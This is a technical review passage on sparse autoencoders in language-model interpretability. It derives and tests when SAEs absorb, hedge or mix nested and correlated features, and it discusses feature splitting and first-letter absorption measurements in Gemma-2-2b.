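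Now suppose the features vary in strength, with the parent at s and the child at t on a given input. If s is larger, the merged latent can write equal amounts of both and the parent's latent can add the missing part, which takes two latents, the same as the separate dictionary. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption, because the parent's latent still fires, but only weakly. If t is larger, the merged latent writes too much of the parent, and the parent's latent cannot subtract the excess because latent values are never negative. Using the merged latent alone then leaves a squared error of (t − s)²/2. For t = 1 and s = 0.6 the error is 0.08, so the separate latents have a lower loss on that input if the penalty per active latent is less than 0.08.

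### What independence changes

Now suppose the child sometimes appears without the parent, and let q be the probability that the parent is present when the child is. The loss on an input is the squared error plus λ for each active latent, and each dictionary can use the non-negative code with the lowest loss for every input. We assume λ is below 1, because above that, ignoring a lone feature would give a lower loss than representing it.

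The two dictionaries differ in cost only when the child is present:

- If the parent is present too, the separate dictionary pays 2λ and the merged one pays λ, so merging saves λ.
- If the child is alone, the separate dictionary pays λ. The merged one can fire its merged latent at 0.71, which leaves a squared error of 1/2 and costs λ + 1/2 in total, or it can use no latent and pay 1. Merging therefore loses 1/2 or 1 − λ, whichever is smaller.

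Merging pays on average when

qλ > (1 − q) × min(1/2, 1 − λ).

For q of at least 1/2, this means λ > (1 − q)/(2q). For smaller q, it means λ > 1 − q.

| Chance that the parent is present, given the child | Price above which merging pays |
|---|---|
| 1 (nested) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 (independent, parent on 20% of inputs) | 0.8 |

With a sparsity penalty of 0.8, activating a latent adds four fifths as much to the loss as leaving a whole feature out of the reconstruction. An SAE would then represent little besides strong features. Merging independent features therefore lowers the loss only at penalties that nobody would choose for recovering features, whereas merging nested features lowers it at any penalty. Correlated features that are not nested, such as "rain" and "umbrella", fall between these cases.

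The child's own frequency affects how much merging saves, but not the threshold. For a nested child active on 5 percent of inputs, merging saves 0.05λ on average. For a child a hundred times rarer, it saves only 0.0005λ, which pushes training much less strongly toward the merged solution.

This calculation only illustrates the incentive, since it compares two fixed dictionaries with two latents each. A wider SAE could keep the separate latents and add a third for the combination. Its loss would then be λ lower whenever both features are present and unchanged when the child is alone, even if the features are independent. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes this problem as feature composition, in which a latent for "red triangle" can give the same reconstruction as separate latents for "red" and "triangle" with a lower L0. Independence makes such latents less useful because the combinations are rarer,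 occurring in 1 percent of inputs instead of 5 in the example.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) examines local optima, which are dictionaries that no small change can improve. It finds that dictionary learning stably recovers sparse, independent features. More generally, dictionary learning favours features that can be turned off without changing the range of values the others can take. Nested features such as "animal" and "dog" don't meet this condition, because turning off "animal" forces "dog" to zero.

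### Proofs of absorption

Chanin and colleagues prove their result for an SAE with an L1 penalty by moving gradually from separate to merged latents. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. The parent's latent reads the direction p − δc and writes p, while the child's latent reads c and writes c + δp. When the parent is alone, the latent values are 1 and 0. When both features are present, they are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

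(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c.

Reconstruction is exact for every δ. The expected L1 penalty is P(both) × (2 − δ) + P(parent alone), which falls steadily as δ rises, from 0.25 to 0.20 with the frequencies used above. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the penalty all the way from the true features to full absorption, which comparing only the two endpoints would not show.

The final L1 penalty is 0.20 here, compared with 0.22 in the earlier table, because the proof allows the child's decoder direction to grow from length 1 to length 1.41. An SAE can always reduce an L1 penalty by lengthening its decoder directions and shrinking its latent values to match. But the objective still favors merging the features when all lengths are held at 1. The penalty for an input containing both features is then 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ rises from 0 to 1.

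The slope depends on the kind of penalty. Any penalty that grows with each latent's value produces a slope, but a pure count of active latents does not, because both latents remain active until δ reaches 1, where the count drops from two to one. A JumpReLU SAE could reach that drop earlier, once 1 − δ falls below the threshold of the parent's latent. TopK has no sparsity penalty and instead limits the number of active latents. If the limit is one, the separate dictionary must drop a feature whenever both are present, while the merged one need not. If the limit is generous, neither dictionary has an advantage on this pair, though in an SAE with many features the merged dictionary frees a place for another latent.

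The proof also assumes that the child never appears alone. Dropping that assumption gives an instructive result. When the child is alone, these weights write an unwanted δp, for a squared error of δ². If λ is now the price per unit of latent value, the best δ is

δ = λq / (2(1 − q)),

up to a maximum of 1. At λ = 0.1, a child that appears with its parent 95 percent of the time gives δ = 0.95, which is almost full absorption. Independent features with the parent at 20 percent give about 0.01. An L1 penalty thus tilts the child's latent slightly towards the parent even when the features are independent, but by too little for most toy experiments to notice.

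Chanin and colleagues follow a single path through the SAE's possible weights and say that their conclusion depends on the SAE learning weights on that path. The straight-line argument above removes that restriction for two features of fixed strength. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) cites a proof, from a research agenda by Lionel Levine, of the same result that the best dictionary for a nested pair has one direction on the parent and one on the normalised sum. The question is open for larger sets of features. Classical theorems guarantee that dictionary learning recovers the true directions if the combinations of active features are well spread. Network activations violate this condition because their features co-occur, as *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) notes. Levine poses the open problem of determining when the best dictionaries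 recover the true directions and when they merge co-occurring ones.

Tang and colleagues explain absorption without relying on a sparsity penalty. In their example, a "dog" latent responds to four breeds. They prove that if an encoder can produce this pattern, some encoder can also produce one where a breed, such as the Border Collie, has its own latent and the "dog" latent responds only to the other three. They link such patterns to partial minima, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the loss, so training may get stuck there. This shows that absorption is possible and might persist, but not that training tends to produce it. Their argument also relies on a one-feature-at-a-time loss, which does not suit nested features.

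### The HiPACE boundary

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for when absorption begins, but uses the term differently. In its generator, K children (such as apple, banana and pear) share a parent direction v. Child i's direction is v + αrᵢ, where the directions rᵢ are perpendicular to v and to one another, and α sets how much the children differ. Each child fires independently. If k of them are active, the activation is kv plus α times the sum of their rᵢ.

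They compare two ways of encoding such an activation. One latent per active child reproduces it exactly and costs λk. A single latent for v, firing at strength k, costs only λ but omits everything that distinguishes the children, which adds a squared error of α²k. The single latent is cheaper when λ exceeds

λ = α²k/(k − 1).

The boundary value of λ is 2α² with two active children and about 1.33α² with four. For example, when α = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, two active children give a loss of 0.8 with separate latents and 0.9 with the parent latent, so the separate latents remain. With four active children, the losses are 1.6 and 1.4, so the parent latent replaces the separate ones. With only one active child, the parent latent never gives the lower loss.

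Zhang and colleagues call this replacement absorption. It is nearly the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues describe, where a child's latent takes over the parent's direction and the reconstruction stays perfect. Here the parent's latent replaces the children's, and the SAE no longer distinguishes an apple from a pear. What Zhang and colleagues call child coding, in which each child's latent writes v as well as its own rᵢ, is full absorption in Chanin and colleagues' sense. Their comparison leaves out the dictionary with one latent for v and one for each rᵢ. Its sparsity penalty would be λ(k + 1), always λ more than that of child coding. So even in Zhang and colleagues' own generator, absorption as Chanin and colleagues define it lowers the loss for every positive λ, with no threshold.

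Zhang and colleagues say that their theorem covers only their own notion of absorption, which is one of several. They hypothesise that Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested sub-dictionaries so that the first latents must reconstruct the activation without the rest, lower their boundary to α². This would make the parent replace its children sooner. Other researchers report that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption in the original sense, which is compatible with the hypothesis because the two notions differ. Zhang and colleagues also suggest, by a looser argument, that the boundary falls by a factor of 1 − k/K for archetypal SAEs, whose decoder directions must be weighted averages of training samples, so it halves when half the family is active.

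They first checked the formula on synthetic data with 30 combinations of family size and α², using 20,000 samples for each. They calculated the loss of both encodings for every sample and recorded the sparsity penalty at which the parent latent gave the lower loss on at least half of the samples with two or more active children. This penalty was within 5.3 percent of the prediction in all 30 cases. The check gives only limited support because it uses the same two loss formulas as the theorem. It confirms that one can insert the most common number of active children into the formula instead of averaging over all numbers, but it involves no training.

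A better test used trained TopK SAEs on 16 combinations. In 12 of them, the SAEs switched from children to parent within one step of the predicted number of allowed latents. The four failures were all in families of 16 children, where the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's distinguishing parts. Zhang and colleagues show that for a fixed number of active children, this mixture is never better than both pure encodings, so their comparison of encodings does not predict it. They attribute the mixture to a difference between which latents a dictionary contains and which fire on each sample. They also report that in further synthetic runs, the boundary still predicted where the SAEs switched to the parent when the correlation between siblings was raised as high as 0.6.

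They then looked for the effect in Pythia-160m, a small language model from EleutherAI, using public TopK SAEs and families of words from WordNet. Before measuring anything, they registered the prediction that families with a higher estimated boundary would have members that share the same strongest latent less often. They required a correlation of −0.6 or lower across 50 families, but found +0.41. Much of this positive correlation came from family size, since members of a small family are more likely to share a strongest latent by chance. After they corrected for size, almost no correlation remained. The same test on a different part of the network gave +0.12 in Pythia-160m and +0.49 in the larger Pythia-410m.

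After this failure, they developed another measure: how closely the SAE's decoder directions match a family's shared direction, minus how closely they match its members' directions on average. Controlling for family size, this difference had a correlation of −0.68 with the predicted ordering at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. They then applied the same procedure, unchanged, to new families and found correlations of −0.61 and −0.91. Families with randomly substituted siblings did not reproduce these values.

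The replication on new families makes a chance finding unlikely, but the test provides little evidence about the boundary itself. Zhang and colleagues estimated the boundary as α²K/(K − 1), using family size K in place of the number of active children k. Once they control for K, only α² can still produce a correlation, so the result suggests that SAEs represent a shared direction better in families whose members differ less. Many theories would predict this, and the factor k/(k − 1) remains untested. The measure also uses the family's mean direction at layer 6 but the direction along which its members vary most at layer 11. The layer-6 version did not outperform random siblings at layer 11, and the signal was weaker at layer 9 and absent at layer 3.

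Two further experiments have similar limits, because neither separates a parent feature from its children. Combining the activations of one to four children made the parent direction more active, as it must if the children share a component. Adding the parent direction to the activations raised the model's preference for words naming the parent category, but adding a child direction had an equally large effect.

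### Trained encoders and real features

All these arguments concern the dictionary and codes with the lowest loss, and a trained SAE may find neither. Its encoder has to produce each code in a single step, so a sparser or more accurate code may exist that the encoder cannot return. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls this shortfall the amortization gap. A one-step encoder with suitable offsets can produce every code that the argument needs in the two-feature example, but it may not be able to do so with hundreds of overlapping directions.

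Plascencia tested whether trained SAEs reach the predicted merged solutions. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, arranged in 128 pairs, and a chosen fraction of the pairs were nested. Plascencia trained 200 ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on ten combinations of nesting, penalty and dictionary size, then another 3,300 on the full grid of 165 combinations with a faster training procedure. None recovered all the features or contained a latent that met the criterion for a merged pair, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. The first 200 SAEs reconstructed the data nearly perfectly, but the median feature's best cosine similarity with any latent was typically 0.5 to 0.7, and the latents fired 10 to 28 times as densely as the planted features. Doubling the training time for one of the combinations changed almost nothing.

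The latents in these SAEs matched neither the true directions nor the merged ones, an outcome that the theory of optimal dictionaries does not predict. But the experiment tested absorption under unfavorable conditions. A nested child fired on only one input in 1,024, so merging it would have improved the sparsity objective very little. Plascencia also notes that adding nested pairs made children rarer as well as dependent, which confounds the two effects. The criteria were strict, and the SAEs lacked refinements that are now common, such as TopK. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in trained SAEs with only four planted features, so training can reach the merged solution when the problem is small.

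The other gap is the derivation's assumption that a language model represents a dog by adding a "dog" direction to the same "animal" direction it uses for other animals. The geometry of word vectors does not establish this, and activations alone cannot. The example's activations, p on some inputs and p + c on others, could equally come from two features that never occur together, "animal other than a dog" along p and "dog" along p + c. Under that description, the merged SAE has recovered the true features exactly and the separate one has failed. In toy data, the experimenter decides which description is correct by planting the features. In a language model, it depends on how later layers use the directions, for instance whether they read "animal" from a dog's activation in the same way as from a cat's.

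## Small experiments with a handful of planted features

A small experiment can test whether training produces the merged latents that the theory predicts. "A is for Absorption", which named the phenomenon, reported the first such test, using four planted features.

### Absorption with four features

The four features had perpendicular directions of length 1 in 50 dimensions, so there was no superposition. Feature 0 fired on 25 percent of samples and each of the others on 5 percent, always at strength 1. The L1 SAE had four latents and trained on 100 million samples. When the features fired independently, it recovered all four perfectly.

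They then let feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did, but kept its overall rate at 5 percent, so any change in the result had to come from the dependence and not from feature 1 becoming rarer. The SAE now showed full absorption. When feature 0 was present without feature 1, its latent fired at 0.99. When both were present, feature 0's latent did not fire, and feature 1's latent fired at 1.42, close to the predicted 1.41. Features 2 and 3 were still independent, and their latents remained perfect.

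Absorption became partial when the parent's strength varied with a standard deviation of 0.1. At a parent strength of 1, the parent's latent fired at 1.14 when the parent was alone and at 0.20 when the child was also present. With the child present, the parent's latent fired at 0.10 for a parent strength of 0.9 and didn't fire for a strength of 0.75, while the child's latent fired at 1.37 for all three strengths.

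The next experiment loosened the dependence so that 5 percent of the child's firings came without the parent. When both features were present, the parent's latent fired at 0.61 with an L1 coefficient of 0.005, but did not fire with a coefficient of 0.02. At the higher coefficient, a child firing alone activated the merged latent at 0.70, and the latent reconstructed half of the child and half of the parent, even though the parent was absent.

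Absorption therefore doesn't require strict nesting, and a heavier penalty increases it, as the theory predicts. However, the trained SAEs reached a degree of absorption δ of about 0.4 and 1 at these two coefficients, well above the best values given by the previous section's formula, about 0.05 and 0.19. The training code may scale the error and the penalty differently from the formula, in which case the coefficients are not comparable.

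### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Absorption requires latents that read one direction and write another, as the parent's latent did in the four-feature SAE. The researchers therefore tried a tied SAE, in which each latent must read and write the same direction. The tied SAE recovered all four features on the nested data.

Tying helps because a tied SAE with both a parent latent and a merged latent would include the parent twice in its reconstruction. Suppose one latent lies along p and the other along (p + c)/√2. On the input p + c, the first would fire at 1 and the second at 1.41, so the reconstruction would be 2p + c.

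The researchers repeated the test with superposition, using ten features in nine dimensions with pairwise cosine similarities of about ±0.1. The ordinary SAE again absorbed the one nested pair. The tied SAE recovered all ten directions, though its reconstruction was no longer perfect.

This fix did not carry over to language models. When the same researchers trained tied SAEs on Gemma-2-2b, they still found problems that looked like absorption. Their toy tests had always used exactly as many latents as features, so they tried other widths.

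Tying still worked when the SAE had more latents than features. One test used four independent features, each firing on 20 percent of samples, and an SAE with eight latents. In the untied SAE, one spare latent duplicated another latent, and one responded to features 0 and 1 together, replacing their separate latents whenever both fired. Independent data can reveal this second failure because it only requires two features that sometimes fire together. The tied SAE learned the four features and left its other latents unused. It also recovered the features when one was the parent of two others.

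Tying an SAE's encoder and decoder weights could fail when the SAE had too few latents. The researchers planted 20 perpendicular features and gave the SAE five latents. From the first feature to the last, firing probability rose to 0.3 and strength fell from 20 to 1. Leaving out a feature adds its firing probability times its squared strength to the expected error, and this product was largest for features 4 to 8. When the features were independent, tied and untied SAEs both recovered exactly those five.

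In the next experiment, feature 12 fired whenever feature 5 or feature 7 did. The tied SAE still had no latent for feature 12, but its latents for features 5 and 7 each took on part of feature 12's direction and a negative component of the other feature's direction. The negative components probably compensate for counting feature 12 twice when features 5 and 7 fire together. SAEs trained on language models almost certainly have fewer latents than the model has features, so an SAE with too few latents is the more realistic case.

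### Hedging in an SAE that is too narrow

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, reduced the problem to two features and a single latent. The features had perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions and had strength 1 whenever they fired. Feature 1 fired on 25 percent of samples. The correct solution is for the latent to represent only feature 1. The researchers varied only how often feature 2 fired with and without feature 1.

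| Relation | Feature 2's rate when feature 1 is present | Feature 2's rate when feature 1 is absent | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | Feature 1 only |
| Nested | 0.2 | 0 | Feature 1, plus about a quarter as much of feature 2 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | Feature 1, plus some of feature 2 if the L1 penalty is low |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | Feature 1, minus some of feature 2 |

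Minimising squared error explains all four rows. Suppose the latent fires at 1 exactly when feature 1 is present. The reconstruction is then either b, when the latent does not fire, or b + d, when it does, where b is the offset and d is the latent's decoder direction. Since feature 2 has no latent, the SAE can only include a fixed amount of it in each of these two values, and squared error is lowest when that amount is the average of feature 2 over the inputs that share that reconstruction.

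When the latent is silent, this average is feature 2's rate in the absence of feature 1, and b supplies it. When the latent fires, the average is feature 2's rate in the presence of feature 1. Since b is already part of the sum, d has to supply the difference:

amount of feature 2 in d = P(2 given 1) − P(2 given not 1)

This gives 0, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 for the four rows. The problem doesn't show up when the features are independent, because the two rates are equal and the offset alone accounts for feature 2. In the independent experiment, the offset contained feature 2's direction at a strength of 0.2.

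Chanin and colleagues also plotted the loss directly for a tied SAE with one latent and a nested pair. The parent was present alone on 30 percent of inputs and with its child on 10 percent. If the latent's direction is at an angle θ to the parent's, tilted towards the child's, the expected squared error is

0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ).

This is 0.10 for the correct solution, θ = 0, and falls to a minimum of 0.07 at about 17 degrees. Adding an L1 penalty did not move the minimum.

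An L1 penalty can prevent hedging only if mixing the features makes the latent fire on more inputs. With positively correlated features, an encoder that partly reads feature 2 also fires when feature 2 is present alone, and raising the L1 coefficient from 0.001 to 0.1 removed the mixing. A higher penalty did not help when feature 2 was nested, because it then never appears alone, or when the mixed-in component was negative, because that only makes the latent fire less.

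A shortage of latents causes this. When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE a second latent, it recovered both features perfectly, whether they were positively or negatively correlated, even at the low penalty. With a nested pair of features, a second latent leads to absorption instead.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity objective | Squared reconstruction error |
| Latents | Both features have one | One feature has none |
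| Dependence needed | Nesting, or something close to it | Any correlation |
| Encoder and decoder | Change differently | Change in the same way |
| Effect of a wider SAE | Worse | Better |

Hedging changes a latent's encoder and decoder directions alike (fourth row), so a high cosine similarity between them cannot rule out hedging. If anything, a high similarity is evidence against absorption. This affects how to read the results of Zhang and colleagues, who describe hedging as a mismatch between the two directions. They conclude that hedging doesn't explain their results in Pythia-160m because the median similarity was 0.94.

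### Hedging in language models

In a language model, nobody knows which features lack a latent, so Chanin and colleagues measured what happens when an SAE gains latents. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents and continued training for another 250 million. As a control, they also continued training the original SAE for the same time. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should have changed along the new latent's direction. Their score, the hedging degree, is the average size of this change minus the change along 64 random directions.

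They applied this to SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Hedging was much greater in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but even the widest SAEs showed some. The layer and the L0 had little effect, although BatchTopK SAEs with a very low L0 showed somewhat more hedging.

They also added one latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent responded to links to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that such links use. This fits the nested case, since "rel" also appears in other kinds of link.

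Chanin and colleagues argue that the score cannot include absorption, because absorption changes the parent's encoder but not its decoder. This is true if the new latent represents a child of an existing one. If it represents a parent, absorption could add more of the parent's direction to the decoders of existing child latents. The score measures only the size of a change, so it would count this as hedging. The trend with width is still convincing, because the score fell in wider SAEs, where absorption gets worse.

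Choosing the right SAE width isn't enough to avoid both absorption and hedging. Matryoshka SAEs, whose inner levels are in effect narrow SAEs, reduce absorption but increase hedging.

### An L0 that is too low

An SAE with a latent for every feature can still represent the features poorly if too few latents can fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, planted five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each fired on 40 percent of samples, so two were active on average. Feature 0 had a correlation of +0.4 with each of the other four, which were not correlated with one another. Each of the four therefore fired on 64 percent of the samples that contained feature 0 and on 24 percent of those that didn't.

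A BatchTopK SAE with five latents recovered every feature at an L0 of 2. BatchTopK fixes only the average L0 over a batch, so the L0 could also be set to 1.8. At that setting, the latents for features 1 to 4 each took on a positive part of feature 0 and no part of one another. This SAE had started from the correct solution, so training moved it away from the true features.

When the correlation was −0.4, the same four latents took on a negative part of feature 0. With zero correlation, an L0 of 1.8 caused no mixing. Someone who tested only independent features would conclude that a slightly low L0 does no harm.

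The mixing increased as the correlation strengthened towards ±0.5 and as the L0 fell from 2.0 to 1.7. Below 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also let the feature directions overlap slightly to imitate superposition. They used an L0 of 1.9 for this test because 1.8 damaged the SAE too much. They found the same pattern, with more noise.

The mechanism resembles hedging. If three features are active and only two latents can fire, one feature is missing from the reconstruction. A latent that fires can reduce the error by including part of a feature that often occurs with its own.

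Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the squared error when some inputs have more active features than the SAE can have active latents. Let A be the event that latent i fires while feature j is present but its latent is not among those selected. Tilting latent i slightly towards feature j then changes the expected error at the rate

−2 P(A) E[mᵢmⱼ given A],

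where mᵢ and mⱼ are the strengths of the two features.

This result doesn't fully match their experiments. Strengths are positive, so the rate is always negative, and the proof implies positive mixing between any two features that ever co-occur. The trained SAEs showed no mixing between uncorrelated features and negative mixing between negatively correlated ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the correlation determines the sign of the expectation, but a product of two positive numbers cannot have a negative average. A more likely explanation is that the proof leaves out the offset b, which the trained SAEs had. As in hedging, the offset can supply a feature's average, so only departures from the average affect the latents.

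The next experiment had 50 planted features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and firing probabilities that fell from 0.345 to 0.05. The paper gives the true L0 as 11, although the stated probabilities add up to about 9.9. An SAE with 50 latents and an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. Many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, but none were at an L0 of 5, where the latents for the most frequent features were the worst.

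Starting training with too low an L0 also caused errors that persisted. An SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training still had many wrong latents at the end, whereas one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 recovered the features.

These results undermine the common practice of comparing SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the one with the lower error. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true directions had 4.88. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* describes a more extreme case with the same toy data. At an L0 of 1, the trained SAE's latents had almost no relation to the planted features, yet it reconstructed the data better than the correct dictionary did.

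### Checking the L0 without knowing the features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions as a check that needs no planted features. Suppose the true directions are perpendicular and two latents contain amounts γ₁ and γ₂ of the same third feature. Their cosine similarity is then γ₁γ₂ instead of zero, so widespread mixing raises the average. In the 50-feature experiment, the average was lowest at the true L0. This remained roughly true when they squeezed the 50 features into 40 dimensions.

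They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. The average rose sharply when the L0 fell below about 200. Performance on sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can predict a labelled property of the text, peaked at an L0 near 200. Most of the public SAEs they looked up had an L0 below 100.

But for one layer of Gemma, the average was almost flat over a wide range of higher L0 values, with its minimum somewhere in that range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend the check mainly to rule out an L0 that is clearly too low. The check also requires training a separate SAE for each L0.

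The argument for the check also assumes that features are perpendicular. Li and colleagues found that latents in Gemma that fire together tend to point in similar directions. If the model's own features do the same, the dictionary with the lowest average similarity may not be the correct one. The agreement with sparse probing is better evidence for an L0 near 200 than the cosine similarities alone.

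### Strengths and limits of the design

Most of these experiments have unusually good controls. In these, the SAE recovered the correct features when they fired independently, then failed when the researchers changed one probability or correlation, so the dependence almost certainly caused the failure. The untied SAE with spare latents is an exception because it failed even on independent features.

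To isolate one failure, the researchers had to prevent the others. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, an earlier version of the low-L0 experiment with 20 features, gave the feature strengths a standard deviation of 0.15 to prevent absorption. An SAE trained on a language model can have all these problems at once, and they can interact. Hedging adds a positive part of the child's direction to the parent's encoder, while absorption adds a negative part. In a toy SAE with one parent and three equally frequent children, Chanin and colleagues weighted the two effects so that they almost cancelled. When the children had different frequencies, no single weighting worked for all three. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built their benchmark generator to combine correlation and hierarchy at a much larger scale.

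The features in these experiments also fire far more often than most SAE latents in language models. Their rates are mostly between 5 and 40 percent, compared with averages near 0.1 percent in GPT2-Small. Merging saves less when the child feature is rarer, so the incentive for absorption is much stronger in the toy data than it would be for a typical rare feature.

It is unclear whether the results hold with many features in strong superposition. In Plascencia's 256-feature experiment, nesting had almost no effect. In the best settings, the SAEs matched 4.6 percent of the features when none were nested and 4.5 percent when all of them were in nested pairs. But this is weak evidence that nesting is harmless at that size, because the SAEs recovered so few independent features that there was little recovery for nesting to damage.

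The researchers also chose which dependence to plant after seeing the failure they wanted to explain. They noticed that a latent in Gemma Scope responded to words starting with S but missed the word "short", suspected that co-occurring features were the cause, and built toy data with features that co-occurred. The toy results show that co-occurrence is enough to produce such gaps, but not how many of the gaps in a real SAE have this cause, or what effect kinds of dependence that nobody has yet thought to plant would have.

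## Feature splitting and absorption measured in language models

Researchers saw feature splitting in language models as soon as they trained SAEs of several sizes on the same activations. Absorption took about a year longer to find, because people can't notice that a latent failed to fire unless they know when it should have.

### Splitting across dictionary sizes

Bricken and colleagues compared SAEs with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on their one-layer model. The smallest had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The middle one had three, and the largest had many more.

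One of the three latents fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings it fired on and found ordinary text. Together, the three covered roughly the same tokens as the original latent. The split also matched a difference in what the model should predict. The digit latent gave less support to a digit as the next token, because the tokenizer would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token.

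Splits in technical writing were similar. A latent in the smallest SAE fired on "the" in mathematical prose and promoted continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem". Larger SAEs had one latent for "the" in machine learning, which promoted "dataset" and "classifier", and another for "the" in abstract algebra, which promoted "quotient" and "subgroup". Latents merged as well as split from one size to the next, so they did not form a neat tree.

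Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE of unlimited size would return an idealised set of features, many of them in tight clusters of similar directions. A smaller SAE would then summarise these features coarsely, and choosing the right number of latents would matter less than it seems. They added that, in their earlier toy models, they had not adequately studied highly correlated features with similar effects on the output.

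The summary picture works if a general latent either activates on every case it appears to cover or is fully replaced by more specific latents, so it fails if a larger SAE keeps a latent that looks general but doesn't activate on some of those cases.

### First letters as known labels

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al.) uses spelling to find such gaps. Every English token in a model's vocabulary has a known first letter, so the labels are complete and need no judgement. The model receives each token as a unit rather than as letters, so it has to learn the spelling. Gemma-2-2b names first letters reliably. Spelling also provides a hierarchy. Because "short" starts with S, a feature for "short" is a child of a feature for "starts with S".

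They wrote prompts that gave the first letters of a few example words and asked for the first letter of a new word, such as "dog". They recorded the activation at the new word and trained a linear probe for each letter on 80 percent of the tokens. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, so its accuracy shows how well a single direction reveals the letter. For each letter, they took the SAE latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's and tested how well it detected that letter on the remaining 20 percent.

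They did this for the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. No SAE matched the probes' F1 score. Latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, while a high L0 gave the reverse. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 differed between letters, and the lowest L0 was best for rare letters such as Z.

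A latent might miss words because its threshold is too high, so low recall alone does not establish absorption. Chanin and colleagues followed one case in detail. A layer-3 SAE with an L0 of 59 had a latent that detected words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", but another latent, which responded to variants of that word, did. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

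To test whether the model used this contribution, they ablated each latent in turn by setting it to zero. They measured the change in the difference between the model's score for the correct letter and its average score for the other letters. Ablating the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. After they removed the S-probe component from the "short" latent's direction, ablating what remained had no significant effect.

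This second ablation gives evidence on whether the two features are really nested, which activations alone cannot settle. If they were not, the model could read the first letter of "short" from something specific to that word. Instead, it relied on a direction that "short" shares with other S words. In this case, at least, the features do seem to be nested, and the main latent fails to fire on "short" when it should.

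### Counting splits and absorptions

Several latents may legitimately represent the same letter, so Chanin and colleagues had to identify splits before they could count absorptions. They used k-sparse probing, which trains a probe on only k latents. They trained a probe on all the latents with an L1 penalty, kept the k latents with the largest weights, and trained a new probe on those. If going from k to k + 1 latents raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted the added latent as a split.

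In one layer-0 SAE, for example, separate latents responded to lowercase and uppercase L. Adding the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and no later addition raised it by more than 0.01. There was no such jump for the letter N. Splitting was more common in SAEs with a low L0.

They then calculated the absorption rate for each letter as follows:

1. Take the letter's main latent and any splits.
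2. Find test tokens on which the probe recognises the letter but all of these latents are silent, sampling 200 if there are more.
3. Estimate the effect of ablating each active latent, using a faster approximation based on gradients.
4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

absorption rate = absorptions / tokens whose letter the probe correctly recognises

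Suppose the probe recognises 1,000 S words, the main latents miss 150 of them, and a single other latent dominates on 60 of those 150. The absorption rate is then 6 percent, and the other 90 misses remain unexplained.

The similarity threshold of 0.025 is weak, because a random direction in Gemma-2-2b's 2,304-dimensional activation space would exceed it about one time in nine. Chanin and colleagues use the threshold mainly to avoid unnecessary ablations, and say that most absorbing latents have similarities of 0.05 to 0.15. The ablation is the stronger check, but the routine count doesn't include removing the probe direction to see whether the effect disappears, the step that made the "short" case so convincing.

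The rate is conservative in other respects, because it misses cases where the main latent still fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also works only up to layer 17, because around layer 18 the model copies the first letter to the position where it will answer, and ablating anything at the original word then has little effect.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0, as the sparsity explanation predicts. It varied greatly between letters but showed no clear trend across layers. They also found absorption in SAEs that they trained with an L1 penalty or TopK on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The L1 SAEs showed absorption even though they reconstructed well, explaining between 74 and 89 percent of the variance.

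A separate experiment suggests that the gaps matter in practice. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. With the best SAEs, this changed the answer completely for some tokens and had no effect on others. Absorption would explain this difference, because switching off a latent does nothing on a word where it is already inactive.

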